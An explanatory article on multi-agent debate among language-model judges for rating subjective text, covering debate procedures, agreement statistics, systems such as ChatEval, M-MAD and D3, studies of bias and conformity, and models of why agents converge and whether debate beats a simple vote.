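# Multi-agent debate for rating subjective text: how it works and how it fails

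## What a debated rating is and how it can be checked

In multi-agent debate, several language-model agents answer the same question separately, see one another's answers or reasons, and may revise their own over one or more rounds. An agent here is one running copy of a language model with its own prompt. A debated rating is the final number the debate produces when the question is how neutral an article is, or how coherent an essay is on a scale from 1 to 5. Researchers already use language models to score essays, summaries and chatbot answers, mostly because human raters are slow and expensive. Debate is meant to get better scores from the same models, on the theory that a group of agents will catch mistakes that a single agent would miss.

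The method dates from 2023 and was first used for tasks other than rating. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) had copies of ChatGPT solve arithmetic problems and answer factual questions, read the other copies' solutions and answer again. In *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, Liang and colleagues (2023) had two models debate translation and trick arithmetic problems, with a third model as judge.

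"Debate" also refers to a different procedure, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed in *AI safety via debate*. Two agents argue in front of a human, who picks the one that gave the most true and useful information. The aim is to help people oversee systems on questions too hard for them to judge directly. In a test of this procedure, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. The agents in such a debate never have to agree, so such results are not evidence that a score agents agree on is a good one.

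### The procedure

A rating debate starts with a rubric, which names the property being rated and describes what earns each score, and a scale, which sets the available numbers. Each agent receives the same text and gives a first score with a short written reason before seeing any other agent's output.

The program that runs the debate then copies the other agents' scores and reasons into each agent's prompt and asks for an updated score. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 141 studies containing 151 distinct designs. In 72.2% of the designs, every agent's messages went to every other agent. Agents wrote simultaneously in 47.0% and took turns in 42.4%. When agents take turns, an early speaker can anchor the later ones. Some designs share the reasons but hide the scores. Many add role prompts, which instruct an agent to keep a particular attitude,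 such as strict or lenient.

The exchange repeats until a stopping rule ends it. The debate may stop after a fixed number of rounds, when all the agents agree (usually with a cap on rounds in case they never do), or when a separate judge agent decides the matter is settled, as in the design of Liang and colleagues. The answers tend to become more similar over the rounds. This is called convergence, and it does not imply that the answers are accurate. Du and colleagues noticed it early on and described their agents as relatively "agreeable", perhaps because of training on instructions or human feedback.

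The last step is to combine the last-round scores into one. Majority vote is the most common method. Motger and colleagues found it in 46.4% of the 97 designs that had a formal rule, against 4.1% for averaging, though most of those debates were about questions with a right answer rather than ratings on a scale. The choice of method can change a rating. Scores of 2, 4 and 5 have a mean of 3.67, a median of 4 and no majority. If the lowest score were 1 instead of 2, the mean would fall to 3.33 but the median would still be 4. *DLawBench* (2026), a benchmark of legal consultations with three model judges, uses the median so that one unusually strict or lenient judge cannot skew the result. Switching to the mean would have moved two of its headline scores by about 0.04 on average. The other option is a final judge agent that reads the whole discussion and sets the rating, but then the rating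 again depends on one model's judgment.

### What a rating can be right about

Unlike an arithmetic answer, which is right or wrong, a neutrality score can only be close to or far from a human judgement, and someone has to choose whose judgement to use. The chosen human score or label is called the reference rating, and closeness to it is called human alignment.

Most studies use the average of human ratings as the reference. *Beyond Consensus* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2026), for instance, used the mean of two evaluators' scores for each of 600 Korean essays. Averaging reduces the effect of individual carelessness, but it also hides disagreement. A text that four raters all score 3 gets the same reference as one that two raters score 1 and two score 5.

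Expert labels don't always provide a clear standard for checking a rating, because experts disagree too. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three examiners graded Thai bar-exam essays and agreed on most answers. On the contested ones, one examiner gave scores of 1 to 2 and the other two gave scores of 6 to 8. The mean of the three would be near 5, a score that none of them gave. Two of the model judges averaged 4.67 and 4.50 on those same answers, so they would look well aligned with the mean without matching any of the examiners.

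Researchers can also analyze the disagreeing groups separately and look for acceptance by both. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked 7,434 people in the United States for their positions on contested issues (four per person, from a set of 20) and their approval of AI responses about those issues, then computed approval separately for each side. This method preserves the disagreement between the sides, but it still averages over the people within each side, and the researchers have to choose the question that divides people into sides.

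Adding raters only partly helps with disagreement. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) separates two sources of it: people may differ about which label is right, and a person with a settled view may express it inconsistently. Extra raters average out the inconsistency but don't remove the differences of view, which often account for more of the disagreement. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two datasets of human preferences in which over 30% of examples contained disagreement, and fewer than a quarter of those cases were due to simple error.

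The rating form can also distort the agreement figure. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, point out that a rater who finds both "yes" and "no" reasonable must usually pick one. If people and models break such ties differently, the figure partly reflects that difference. When the researchers had five commercial models rate toxicity, the usual validation method selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allowed for several reasonable answers.

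### Measuring closeness

Root-mean-square error (RMSE) gives the typical distance from the reference in scale points. For $n$ texts with machine ratings $r_i$ and reference ratings $h_i$,

$$\mathrm{RMSE}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (r_i-h_i)^2}.$$

Because of the squaring, one miss of two points counts as much as four misses of one point.

Spearman correlation, written $\rho$, compares only the order in which the machine and reference ratings place the texts. Each text has one rank by machine rating and one by reference rating, and $d_i$ is the difference between text $i$'s two ranks. If there are no ties among the $n$ texts in either ranking, $\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$, which runs from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse order.

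A judge can do better than another on one measure and worse on the other. Suppose humans give three essays 2, 3 and 4. A judge that gives 1, 2 and 3 has the order exactly right ($\rho=1$) and an RMSE of 1.0. A judge that gives 3, 2 and 4 has a smaller RMSE, 0.82, but a $\rho$ of only 0.5. RMSE matters for assigning grades, while $\rho$ matters for picking the ten most slanted drafts from a pile, since that depends on their order. Song and colleagues sensibly report both.

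For labels such as "biased" and "neutral" the obvious statistic is the share of texts on which two raters match, and it misleads when one label dominates. Two raters who each call 90% of texts neutral, quite independently of each other, will match on 82% of them by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. If those two raters match on 85% of texts, kappa is 0.17. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) offers the rule of thumb that a reliable model judge matches humans on more than 80% of items with a kappa above 0.6. This pair would pass the first half of the test and fail the second badly.

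Krippendorff's alpha, $\alpha = 1 - D_o/D_e$, compares observed disagreement $D_o$ with the disagreement $D_e$ expected by chance. Like kappa, it corrects for chance agreement. It works with any number of raters, allows missing ratings, and can treat a one-point gap as less serious than a three-point gap. Both statistics are 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Both become unstable when nearly all the texts get the same score, because chance disagreement is then tiny and a few disagreements can sharply lower the value.

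Alpha can also measure how closely humans agree, which gives a level for a machine to match. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) re-examined 124 snippets of computer code that nine students had each rated for readability. Alpha was 0.23 among the students and 0.28 between the model Mistral Large and the students' median rating. This comparison favors the model, because the median smooths out noise in individual ratings, while the students are compared with one another's noisy scores. The researchers therefore compared each student with the median of the other eight. The human figure rose to 0.40, which put the model behind, though the difference was not statistically significant with so few snippets.

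He and colleagues also ran CodeVisionary, a system whose agents score separately and then negotiate towards a shared score, with GPT-5.4-mini as the underlying model. Its alpha on readability was 0.52, well above Mistral Large's. Its alpha was only 0.37 on how well the notes attached to code changes explained the reasons for them, compared with 0.75 for the older GPT-4 as a single judge and 0.78 for a held-out human. The underlying models differ, so neither gap isolates the effect of discussion, but the results show no consistent gain.

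### Agreement without accuracy

Suppose human raters give a news report an average of 4.0 for neutrality. Three agents first give it 2, 4 and 5. Their mean is 3.67, an error of 0.33. They exchange reasons, and at the end of the debate all three give 3. The agents now agree fully, but their error has grown to 1.0.

The agents' average error is 1 point both before the debate, when they missed by 2, 0 and 1, and afterwards, when each misses by 1. The mean is less accurate after the debate because low and high scores no longer cancel. The squared error of the mean equals the agents' average squared error minus the variance of their scores, which is 1.67 − 1.56 = 0.11 before the debate and 1 − 0 = 1 after it. Convergence pushes the variance towards zero, so a debate improves the mean only if it reduces the agents' average squared error by more than the variance it removes, which it might well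 do. If all three agents had settled on 4, the error would have been zero and their agreement would have looked the same.

### Three comparisons for a fair test

A debated rating may be close to the reference even if the debate did nothing to improve it. The first comparison is with a single judge, one model that scores the text once with the same rubric and scale. This baseline is usually easy to beat, because averaging several scores tends to remove noise even without any discussion.

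An experimenter can check a debated rating against an independent panel. Several models, or several runs of one model, score the text without seeing one another's output, and the experimenter averages the scores or takes a vote. *Debate or Vote* (2025) treats a vote on the agents' first answers as a debate with zero rounds, which isolates what the later rounds add. Because those rounds cost money, a fair panel should get as many answers as the debate produces, which is nine for three agents over three rounds.

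Du and colleagues included a majority vote, which debate beat by 85.0% to 81.0% on school mathematics. Both conditions used three agents, so debate used more computation. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) made the comparison more even, across 23 small open-weight models. Debate beat a single agent by 3.3 to 6.6 percentage points on the three question sets that left room for improvement. It had no advantage over a vote among nine independent answers, and on commonsense questions the vote scored 2.3 points higher. Debate still used 3.4 times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) as the vote, because every agent reread its peers' answers each round. These questions had known answers, so whether a panel's average does equally well when rating essays or neutrality should be tested directly.

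The panel's members are "independent" only in the sense that they do not see one another's output, so their errors may still coincide. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) examined nine judges from seven model families deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and estimated that the panel held about as much information as two truly independent votes. If a panel's members all lean the same way, their errors cancel much less than in the example above, however large the panel is.

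The last comparison is a no-peer control, in which an agent reconsiders its answer without seeing any other agent's. Models often change their answers just because a prompt asks them to reconsider. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026), about 37% of answers to hard multiple-choice questions changed with no peer present. Without this control, a rating that fell from 4 to 3 on a five-point scale for this reason would look like the result of persuasion by other agents.

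*The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) included this control. Each agent received the same revision prompt as in the debate, with its own previous answer but without its peers' answers. Another condition inserted reasoning about unrelated problems, to check whether extra text alone affected the results. With teams of ten agents on hard mathematics and science questions, debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as solitary revision and was no more accurate, sometimes less. All three models were small, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and none of the agents had a role prompt.

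## ChatEval and later evaluators that discuss before scoring

ChatEval was the first widely used system in which language models discuss a text before scoring it. Chan, Chen and colleagues (2023) designed it as a team of model referees because careful human evaluation usually involves several annotators. They ran it on ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and GPT-4. Both models are long out of date, so the accuracy figures are mostly of historical interest, but later researchers have reused the design, audited it and built competing systems.

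### Referees with different roles

Each referee reads a question and two chatbots' answers, then scores both answers from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail. Its prompt also contains the discussion so far and one of five roles: a member of the general public, a critic, a news author, a psychologist or a scientist. The critic's role includes instructions, such as questioning the other referees' judgments, while the psychologist's is little more than a job title. All referees in a group use the same model at temperature 0, which means it nearly always picks the most likely next word.

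Chan and colleagues tried three ways of passing messages. In the one-by-one arrangement, referees speak in a fixed order and read everything said before their turn. In simultaneous talk, they all write at once and read one another's messages afterwards. The third is simultaneous talk with a summariser, an extra model that condenses each turn's messages before the referees read them. The referees never have to agree. At the end, the program takes a majority vote if the task is to pick the better answer, or averages the scores if the task is to give one.

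In one published discussion, the referees compared two answers to a question about coping with stress. The first referee preferred the second answer because it had more detail. Another replied that the first answer was more concise, and a third found the two equally valuable. The group ended on a tie, which matched the human verdict. The referees mostly traded preferences about detail and brevity, and none caught a mistake that the others had missed.

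The main test used 80 open-ended questions, each with one answer from ChatGPT and one from Vicuna-13B, an early open model. The reference label was the majority verdict of three human annotators. A single ChatGPT judge matched this label on 53.8% of questions, and two ChatGPT judges that took alternating turns, two each, matched it on 60.0%. For GPT-4, the figures were 61.3% and 63.8%. The gains amount to only five more questions for ChatGPT and two more for GPT-4. Individual annotators matched the majority verdict 71.7% of the time on average.

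ChatEval's baselines did not include an independent panel of referees. The closest baseline was FairEval, an earlier method by Wang and colleagues that averages several assessments from one model over both orders of the answers. FairEval's published results on the same questions were 58.7% with ChatGPT and 62.5% with GPT-4, and ChatEval beat each by one question.

The other test used replies in everyday conversations from the Topical-Chat dataset, with 60 conversations and six systems' replies to each. Discussion raised GPT-4's average Spearman correlation with human scores from 0.658 to 0.684, and ChatGPT's from 0.544 to 0.552. GPT-4's correlation rose for naturalness (0.532 to 0.630) but fell for whether a reply used the supplied facts (0.774 to 0.722), while ChatGPT's fell for both naturalness and coherence. Chan and colleagues also report a 16.3% improvement for GPT-4 over G-Eval, an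 earlier scoring method, but their single GPT-4 judge had already achieved most of that improvement without discussion.

The most useful experiment in the paper concerns the referees' roles. When both ChatGPT referees had the same role prompt, accuracy was 53.8%, the same as the single judge's, probably because two copies of one model at temperature 0 give each other little new information. Different roles might help because the referees correct one another's mistakes, or just because they make different mistakes, in which case a vote without discussion would work as well. Chan and colleagues never tested such a vote among referees with different roles, so their results can't show which explanation is right.

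How the referees exchanged messages mattered about as much as their roles. With three ChatGPT referees, accuracy was 60% when they spoke in turn and 55% in both simultaneous arrangements, which was one question better than the single judge. Nearly all of the gain therefore depended on speaking in turn, which lets early speakers steer later ones. Accuracy peaked at 62.5% with three or four roles and fell with five, and extra turns brought no steady improvement. Three referees speaking in turn scored 60% in one of these experiments and 62.5% in another. This difference, perhaps due to different roles, is as large as GPT-4's whole gain from discussion.

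ChatEval did badly in a later retest. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, measured consistency instead of human alignment. A judge compares two answers, then compares them again in reverse order, and the pair counts as inconsistent if the verdicts conflict. The test had 650 questions with six answers each. With the small model Qwen3-4B, discussion raised the share of inconsistent pairs from 0.129 to 0.334 on an easy set, whose answers came from models of very different ability. On a hard set, whose answers all came from one model, the share rose from 0.386 to 0.651. ChatEval was still less consistent than a judge working alone when the referees wrote simultaneously, when the debate was cut to one round, or when one of the roles was swapped.

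The larger Qwen3-30B also became less consistent on the easy set (0.180 to 0.261) but more consistent on the hard one (0.649 to 0.518). That improvement looks doubtful, because in the same paper's main results Qwen3-30B scored 0.413 on the hard set with no discussion.

Feng, Wang and colleagues also tested two panels of three different models and combined their judgments without discussion. Both panels were slightly more consistent than their best member. The comparison with ChatEval is imperfect because ChatEval's referees all ran on one model. Consistency also doesn't guarantee accuracy, but across thirteen single judges, the less consistent ones made more errors on two benchmarks with known labels ($\rho$ of 0.80 and 0.89).

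### Splitting the rubric and adding voters

*M-MAD* (Feng, Su and colleagues, 2024), a system for grading translations, makes it easier to see where a gain comes from, because its designers removed its parts one at a time. Professional graders often mark individual errors in a translation instead of giving it an overall score. They deduct 5 points for a major error and 1 for a minor one. Earlier automatic methods such as GEMBA-MQM had one model look for every kind of error at once. M-MAD checked accuracy, fluency, style and terminology separately. Whenever a check found an error, two agents debated how serious it was, one defending the initial assessment and the other opposing it. If they did not agree, the initial assessment stood. A final judge then merged the four lists of errors and removed duplicates.

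The experiments all used GPT-4o mini. Each evaluator's score combined four measures of its agreement with human graders, covering both single passages and whole translation systems. On Chinese-to-English translation, M-MAD scored 0.808 and GEMBA-MQM scored 0.784. Without the debate, M-MAD still scored 0.802, so the debate accounted for 0.006 of its 0.024 lead over GEMBA-MQM. Removing the split into four dimensions lowered M-MAD's score by 0.041, to below GEMBA-MQM's. Removing the final judge lowered it by 0.011.

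Even the 0.006 gain probably overstates the benefit of debate, because Feng, Su and colleagues tried four debate formats on the same test data and 0.808 is the score of the best one. Two of the others scored 0.798 and 0.790, worse than no debate. On one of the two measures for single passages, the version without debate also scored slightly higher than the best format (0.519 against 0.517).

Discussion hurt performance when the topic was broad. Three existing debate methods, applied to GEMBA-MQM's undivided lists of errors, scored between 0.665 and 0.728, below the 0.784 those lists scored without debate. After the split, agents who could argue about anything within their dimension scored 0.737, and agents who argued about which category an error belonged to scored 0.666. The only topic that helped was whether an error was major or minor, a narrow question whose answer directly affects the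 score.

A worked example in the paper, a translated review of a watch, also shows how little a matching score can guarantee. The human grader gave −4, for four awkward words. GEMBA-MQM gave −10. M-MAD first found several major errors, downgraded them to minor ones in the debate, merged the duplicates and arrived at exactly −4. But its four errors were a mistranslation, two omissions and one awkward phrase. The totals match, and the reasons for them mostly don't. (The omissions look real, for what it's worth: the translation leaves out the end of the review.)

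*Debate, Deliberate, Decide (D3)* (Harrasse, Bandi and Bandi, 2024) reports much larger gains. D3 is modelled on a courtroom. Advocates argue for each of two chatbot answers, a judge scores the arguments and gives feedback, and five jurors read the anonymised transcript and vote. Each juror has a persona, such as a retired ethics professor or a social worker. In the one-round version, three advocates defend each answer in parallel. The multi-round version has one advocate per answer, and the two reply to each other until the scores settle or the budget runs out.

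The main comparison used MT-Bench, a benchmark of 80 multi-turn conversations, with GPT-4 Turbo in every role. A single judge agreed with human verdicts 72.5% of the time, ChatEval 78.2%, the one-round D3 85.1% and the multi-round D3 86.3%. D3 had similar leads on two other benchmarks. D3 used about 3,050 tokens per verdict with one round and 4,650 with several, compared with 850 for the single judge. The single judge could have voted three times with the tokens used by the one-round version, and five times with those used by the multi-round version. Harrasse and colleagues did not report what such a vote would have scored.

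Harrasse and colleagues varied the number of jurors and whether they had personas. One juror without a persona reached 72.5%, one with a persona 74.8%, five without personas 81.3% and five with personas 85.1%. They conclude that the number of jurors matters most, and these figures support that. The jurors never talk to one another, so this part of the gain comes from extra votes, not from discussion among jurors.

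It is harder to tell what the advocates' arguments add. The lone juror has the same accuracy and kappa as the single judge who saw no debate. If that juror read the debate transcript, the arguments made no difference to either measure. If it didn't, the change from one juror to five also includes the effect of adding the arguments. There is no condition in which five jurors vote on the two answers without the advocates' arguments.

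The personas may matter more for ratings than for factual questions. By task, they added 5.7 percentage points on writing, reasoning, ethics and role-play, and 0.5 on coding, mathematics and factual questions. However, both groups of tasks ended up near 81%, which is hard to reconcile with the overall figure of 85.1%. The multi-round debates rarely took many rounds. About 58% had settled by the second, and forcing debates to continue after that point changed 6% of verdicts.

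*CLIN* (2026) compares debate with a vote, which ChatEval and D3 do not, and it uses stronger models. Gemini, GPT-5 and Claude scored short Persian literary texts for creativity, commented on one another's assessments, and could revise their scores where they disagreed. The debate brought no clear improvement, and its results were almost the same as a majority vote's.

### Biases after the first exchange

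A judge may agree with human labels fairly often and still be easily swayed by irrelevant details, such as which answer comes first. *Judging with Many Minds* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether discussion reduces or increases such biases. The study used four models (GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B, DeepSeek-V3 and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output) and 919 pairs of chatbot answers, 480 from MT-Bench and 439 from CALM-Alignment, a dataset with human preference labels.

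The models judged every pair once with the original prompt and again with an altered one. To test for position bias, the researchers swapped the order of the answers. For verbosity bias, they made the second answer longer without making it better. For bandwagon bias, they added a sentence saying that most people preferred one of the answers. For what they call chain-of-thought bias, they told the judge to reason through the question before looking at the answers. The term "bias" fits this last test poorly, since reasoning first may well improve a verdict. The consistency rate is the share of pairs on which the verdict stayed the same.

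The debate followed ChatEval's design but was reduced to two agents. A judge in the "general public" role scored both answers. A critic, whose prompt encouraged it to disagree, then looked for weaknesses in the judge's reasoning and gave its own scores. The judge could revise its verdict or keep it, and its verdict after three rounds was final. Both agents received the altered prompt.

Consistency fell in the first round in all 72 comparisons, which covered nine pairings of judge and critic, four biases and two datasets. The average drop was between 0.066 and 0.100 (a 95% confidence interval). The drop was largest for the instruction to reason first, at 0.089 to 0.133, and smallest for the majority cue, at 0.029 to 0.060. It was 0.071 to 0.117 for swapping the answers and 0.072 to 0.096 for lengthening one of them. Consistency did not change significantly overall in the second and third rounds.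 It recovered only for the majority cue in round three, by about 0.01 at most.

The size of the drop depended heavily on the critic. These are the consistency rates on MT-Bench when the order of the answers changed, with the Qwen model as judge throughout:

| Critic | Before debate | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.772 | 0.754 | 0.754 | 0.754 |
| The same Qwen model | 0.772 | 0.696 | 0.700 | 0.702 |
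| GPT-4o-mini | 0.772 | 0.621 | 0.637 | 0.642 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.772 | 0.594 | 0.598 | 0.617 |

Capable judges also got worse. DeepSeek-V3's score on the same test fell from 0.821 to 0.715 when a copy of the model acted as critic, and it finished at 0.717.

Ma and colleagues conclude that debate amplifies bias, but their results show that debated verdicts change more often when the prompt changes, which isn't quite the same thing. The consistency rate counts every changed verdict, including one that moves away from the longer answer or against the supposed majority. The study also has no control in which the same debate runs twice on an unaltered prompt. A debate produces a lot of text before the final verdict, and a small early difference can change that verdict. Consistency fell for every alteration, which would also happen if debated verdicts were simply less stable, whether or not the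 agents had become more biased. The researchers ran the models at a temperature of 0.01, which reduces random variation but doesn't stop an altered prompt from leading to a different debate. The critic's instruction to disagree could also lead a judge to change a sound first verdict.

Ma and colleagues also tested a meta-judge, a model that reads the verdicts and reasons of several judges and then issues the final verdict. The judges work separately. In one mode the meta-judge selects the best of their judgments, and in the other it writes its own. Consistency was only 0.014 lower on average than for a single judge, with no significant difference between the modes. Meta-judges reading two judgments did slightly worse than a single judge, and those reading three or four did about as well.

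Meta-judges that read four judgments and wrote their own verdict seemed to improve in one respect: they were more consistent when the order of the answers changed. GPT-4o-mini's score on CALM-Alignment, for example, rose from 0.793 to 0.854. But this was one of 24 subgroup tests and its p-value was 0.046, so it may well be chance. It is safer to conclude that reading several opinions does little harm to consistency, which suggests that the larger drop in the debates came from the back-and-forth or from the critic's instructions.

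The last experiment added one debiased agent. Ma and colleagues used Qwen1.5-32B, an older model, as the critic and applied PINE to it, which changes how a model processes its input so that the order of the two answers cannot affect the result. As a single judge, GPT-4o-mini had a consistency of 0.793 on MT-Bench when the answers swapped places. Three rounds with a GPT-4o-mini critic lowered this to 0.648, while three rounds with the PINE critic raised it to 0.831, with a small rise in each round. Llama-3.3-70B gained much less from the PINE critic, finishing at 0.821 on MT-Bench, against 0.814 alone. On CALM-Alignment it finished at 0.788, still below its 0.823 as a single judge.

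A critic that ignores the order of the answers will tend to push the judge toward the same answer in both orders. This makes the judge more consistent even if that answer is wrong, so the result doesn't show that the verdicts got better. The comparison also lacked an ordinary Qwen1.5 critic. Since critics differed so much in the table above, part of the benefit may come from Qwen1.5 itself and not from PINE. Adding PINE's judgment to the ones a meta-judge read made little difference, and meta-judges selected it less often than chance. Ma and colleagues suggest that the older model's explanations may have been less persuasive.

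Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, provides better evidence that debate can amplify a bias and not just make verdicts unstable, because the study measured which way the verdicts shifted. Groups of six identical agents, all GPT-3.5 or all GPT-4, compared MT-Bench answers written by those two models. At low temperatures, the groups settled within one or two rounds on a preference for their own model's answers, and they agreed less with human labels than they did at higher temperatures.

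Okawa explains this with a model from physics. Let $m_t$ be the balance of votes in round $t$, from −1 (all for one answer) to 1 (all for the other). If $h$ is each agent's own bias, $J$ the pull of the other agents and $T$ the randomness in their choices, then

$$m_{t+1}=\tanh\left(\frac{J m_t+h}{T}\right).$$

With a small bias of $h=0.1$, $J=1$ and an even initial split, the share of votes for the favoured answer rises from 50% to 60%, 77%, 93% and 98% over four rounds at $T=0.5$. At $T=2$, it never exceeds about 55%. The tipping point is $J/T=1$, although the change is gradual in groups of three to ten agents. Models also differ in how strongly they follow their peers. On a separate task about gender stereotypes, Okawa's estimate of this tendency was highest for DeepSeek V3 and slightly negative for the GPT-4.1 models.

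Raters normally use low temperatures because they make results easier to reproduce. ChatEval, M-MAD and the audit by Ma and colleagues all used temperatures at or very near 0, where Okawa's model predicts the strongest lock-in. Okawa found that giving the agents different temperatures, from 1.3 to 1.7, reduced self-preference and improved agreement with human labels compared with giving them all the same temperature. Those temperatures are far higher than raters normally use.

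## Why agents converge, and whether discussion beats a vote

Agents can converge on a rating without learning anything new about the text. The classical model of how this happens comes from the statistician Morris DeGroot, who proposed it in 1974 to describe groups of people. Everyone starts with a number and in each round replaces it with a weighted average of all the current numbers, their own included. Agent $i$'s next score is

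$$x_i(t+1)=\sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j(t),$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the weight that agent $i$ puts on agent $j$'s score, and each agent's weights add up to 1.

Suppose a strict agent gives an essay 2 and a lenient agent gives it 4. In each round, the strict agent puts a weight of 0.9 on its own score and 0.1 on the other's, while the lenient agent uses weights of 0.6 and 0.4. After one round, the strict agent is at 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 4 = 2.2, and the lenient agent is at 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 4 = 3.2. After another round, they are at 2.3 and 2.8. The gap halves each time (2, 1, 0.5), and both scores approach 2.4. Without discussion, the two agents' average would have been 3.

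The lenient agent moves four times as far towards its peer as the strict agent does (0.4 against 0.1), so the strict agent's first score counts four times as much, and the result is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 4 = 2.4. The agent that moves less largely determines the rating, whether or not it is the better judge. These weights are illustrative and don't come from a real model, but in experiments described in the next section, a strict judge did dominate a lenient one.

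A later version, the Friedkin-Johnsen model, adds a permanent pull towards each agent's first score. If both agents give that score a weight of 0.2 and the average above a weight of 0.8, they settle at about 2.27 and 2.93 and never agree.

Language models follow these formulas only loosely. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) fitted both to conversations among agents, including a mixed group of five models such as DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o mini, and they described the conversations well. Influence in the mixed group was very uneven, and agents with extreme positions kept more of their initial opinions. But fitting weights to a finished conversation is easier than predicting where one will end. In the 50 bitcoin discussions of *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (2026), the agents nearly agreed by the end, with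 a standard deviation of 0.083 on a scale from 0 to 1. DeGroot's formula correctly predicted whether they would end up for, neutral or against only 32% of the time, about as often as guessing would.

A weighted average also can't fall outside the range of its inputs. Two agents that start at 2 and 4 can't reach 5 by averaging, even if human raters would give a 5. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) found that some model families leave the initial range, and *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026) found biases that did not depend on the agents' starting opinions. Agents may therefore drift together to a score that none of them gave at first, which could be better or worse than the average.

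### Similar agents and shared mistakes

Estornell and Liu, in *Multi-LLM Debate* (2024), explain convergence through what agents infer from one another's answers. They assume that an agent first forms an idea of what the task is about, which they call a latent concept, and then writes a response that fits it. If $x$ is the task, $\theta$ a concept and $z_1,\dots,z_n$ the responses from the last round, the agent's belief in the concept is

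$$P(\theta\mid x,z_1,\dots,z_n)\;\propto\;P(x\mid\theta)\,P(\theta)\prod_{j=1}^{n}P(z_j\mid\theta).$$

The product at the end of the formula is the peers' influence. Suppose an agent's own reading makes "this article is neutral" four times as likely as "this article is slanted", but each peer's response is twice as likely to come from an agent that finds the article slanted as from one that finds it neutral. Two such responses cancel out the agent's own reading. Five make "slanted" eight times as likely as "neutral". The formula treats every response as separate evidence, even if all five come from copies of one model that misread the same sentence.

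Estornell and Liu derive several results from this. As the number of identical agents grows, the probability that a round of debate changes their most likely concept falls to zero. As the number of similar responses grows, they outweigh the other responses and eventually the task itself. If some agents share a misconception, meaning that a wrong concept seems to them to explain most tasks of a given type better than the right one, the group's expected accuracy falls with every additional agent that shares it. Adding different models may not help much, because their training data overlap. The first two results are limits for very large groups, so they give the direction of the effect in a three-agent debate but not its size.

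The experiments used GPT-3.5, Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B and Mistral 7B, all now old. To test how a majority influences a model, the researchers showed each model 11 responses and varied how many of them gave a chosen answer. The more often that answer appeared, the more likely the model was to repeat it. On three of the four question sets, debate helped less when the agents' first responses were similar.

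Debate among six copies of one model beat a single answer in 15 of 16 comparisons, but it was not compared with a vote, so the gain could come from having six answers. Mixing models did not reliably help. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, six copies of GPT-3.5 scored 63%, while three copies of GPT-3.5 debating three of Mistral scored 52%. Mistral alone scored 48%, so the mixed team was more varied but had weaker members.

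Estornell and Liu then edited the responses between rounds. They removed near-duplicates and responses that strayed from the question, and had a model correct errors in the rest. With all three changes, the GPT-3.5 team's score on TruthfulQA rose from 63% to 69%.

### Why discussion may add nothing to a vote

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) use a simpler model in which agents count their peers' answers and ignore the reasons. It works like an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each possible answer. An agent's chance of giving an answer is that colour's share of the balls. After each round, the agent adds one ball for every answer it sees, its own included. If $a$ of its $A$ balls stand for the correct answer, and $c$ of the $n$ answers it sees are correct, its belief in the correct answer becomes

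$$p_{\text{new}}=\frac{a+c}{A+n}.$$

Suppose five identical agents all see one another's answers. Each starts with five balls, three of them for the correct answer, so its belief in that answer is 0.6. It then adds one ball for each of the five answers. On average, three of those answers are correct, so the new belief is 6/10, the same as before. If four are correct, the belief rises to 0.7, and if only two are, it falls to 0.5. The belief is therefore a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its current value, like a gambler's money in a fair game. The proof requires each agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents it sees, as it does when identical agents all see one another.

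A vote raises accuracy. If five agents are each right 60% of the time and answer independently, the majority is right 68% of the time. Choi and colleagues prove that with enough agents the most common answer is almost certain to be correct, as long as each agent is at least slightly more likely to give the correct answer than any other single answer.

Debate can make the vote less accurate. In the urn example, if the five agents vote after one round of discussion, the majority is right 66.7% of the time, compared with 68.3% without discussion. Each agent is still right 60% of the time on average, but all five have updated on the same lucky or unlucky set of first answers. If they eventually all agreed and each was still right 60% of the time, the vote would be right only 60% of the time.

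The experiments mostly agree with this. Choi and colleagues ran five copies of Qwen2.5-7B or Llama-3.1-8B on seven datasets. A vote on the first answers averaged 76.9% accuracy for Qwen and 72.4% for Llama, while the best debate format averaged 73.8% and 69.9%. They describe the average agent's accuracy over the rounds as essentially flat. That fits Qwen's results on medical questions, which stayed at 80.2% between the first and fifth rounds, but not its results on formal logic, which fell from 49.4% to 40.5%.

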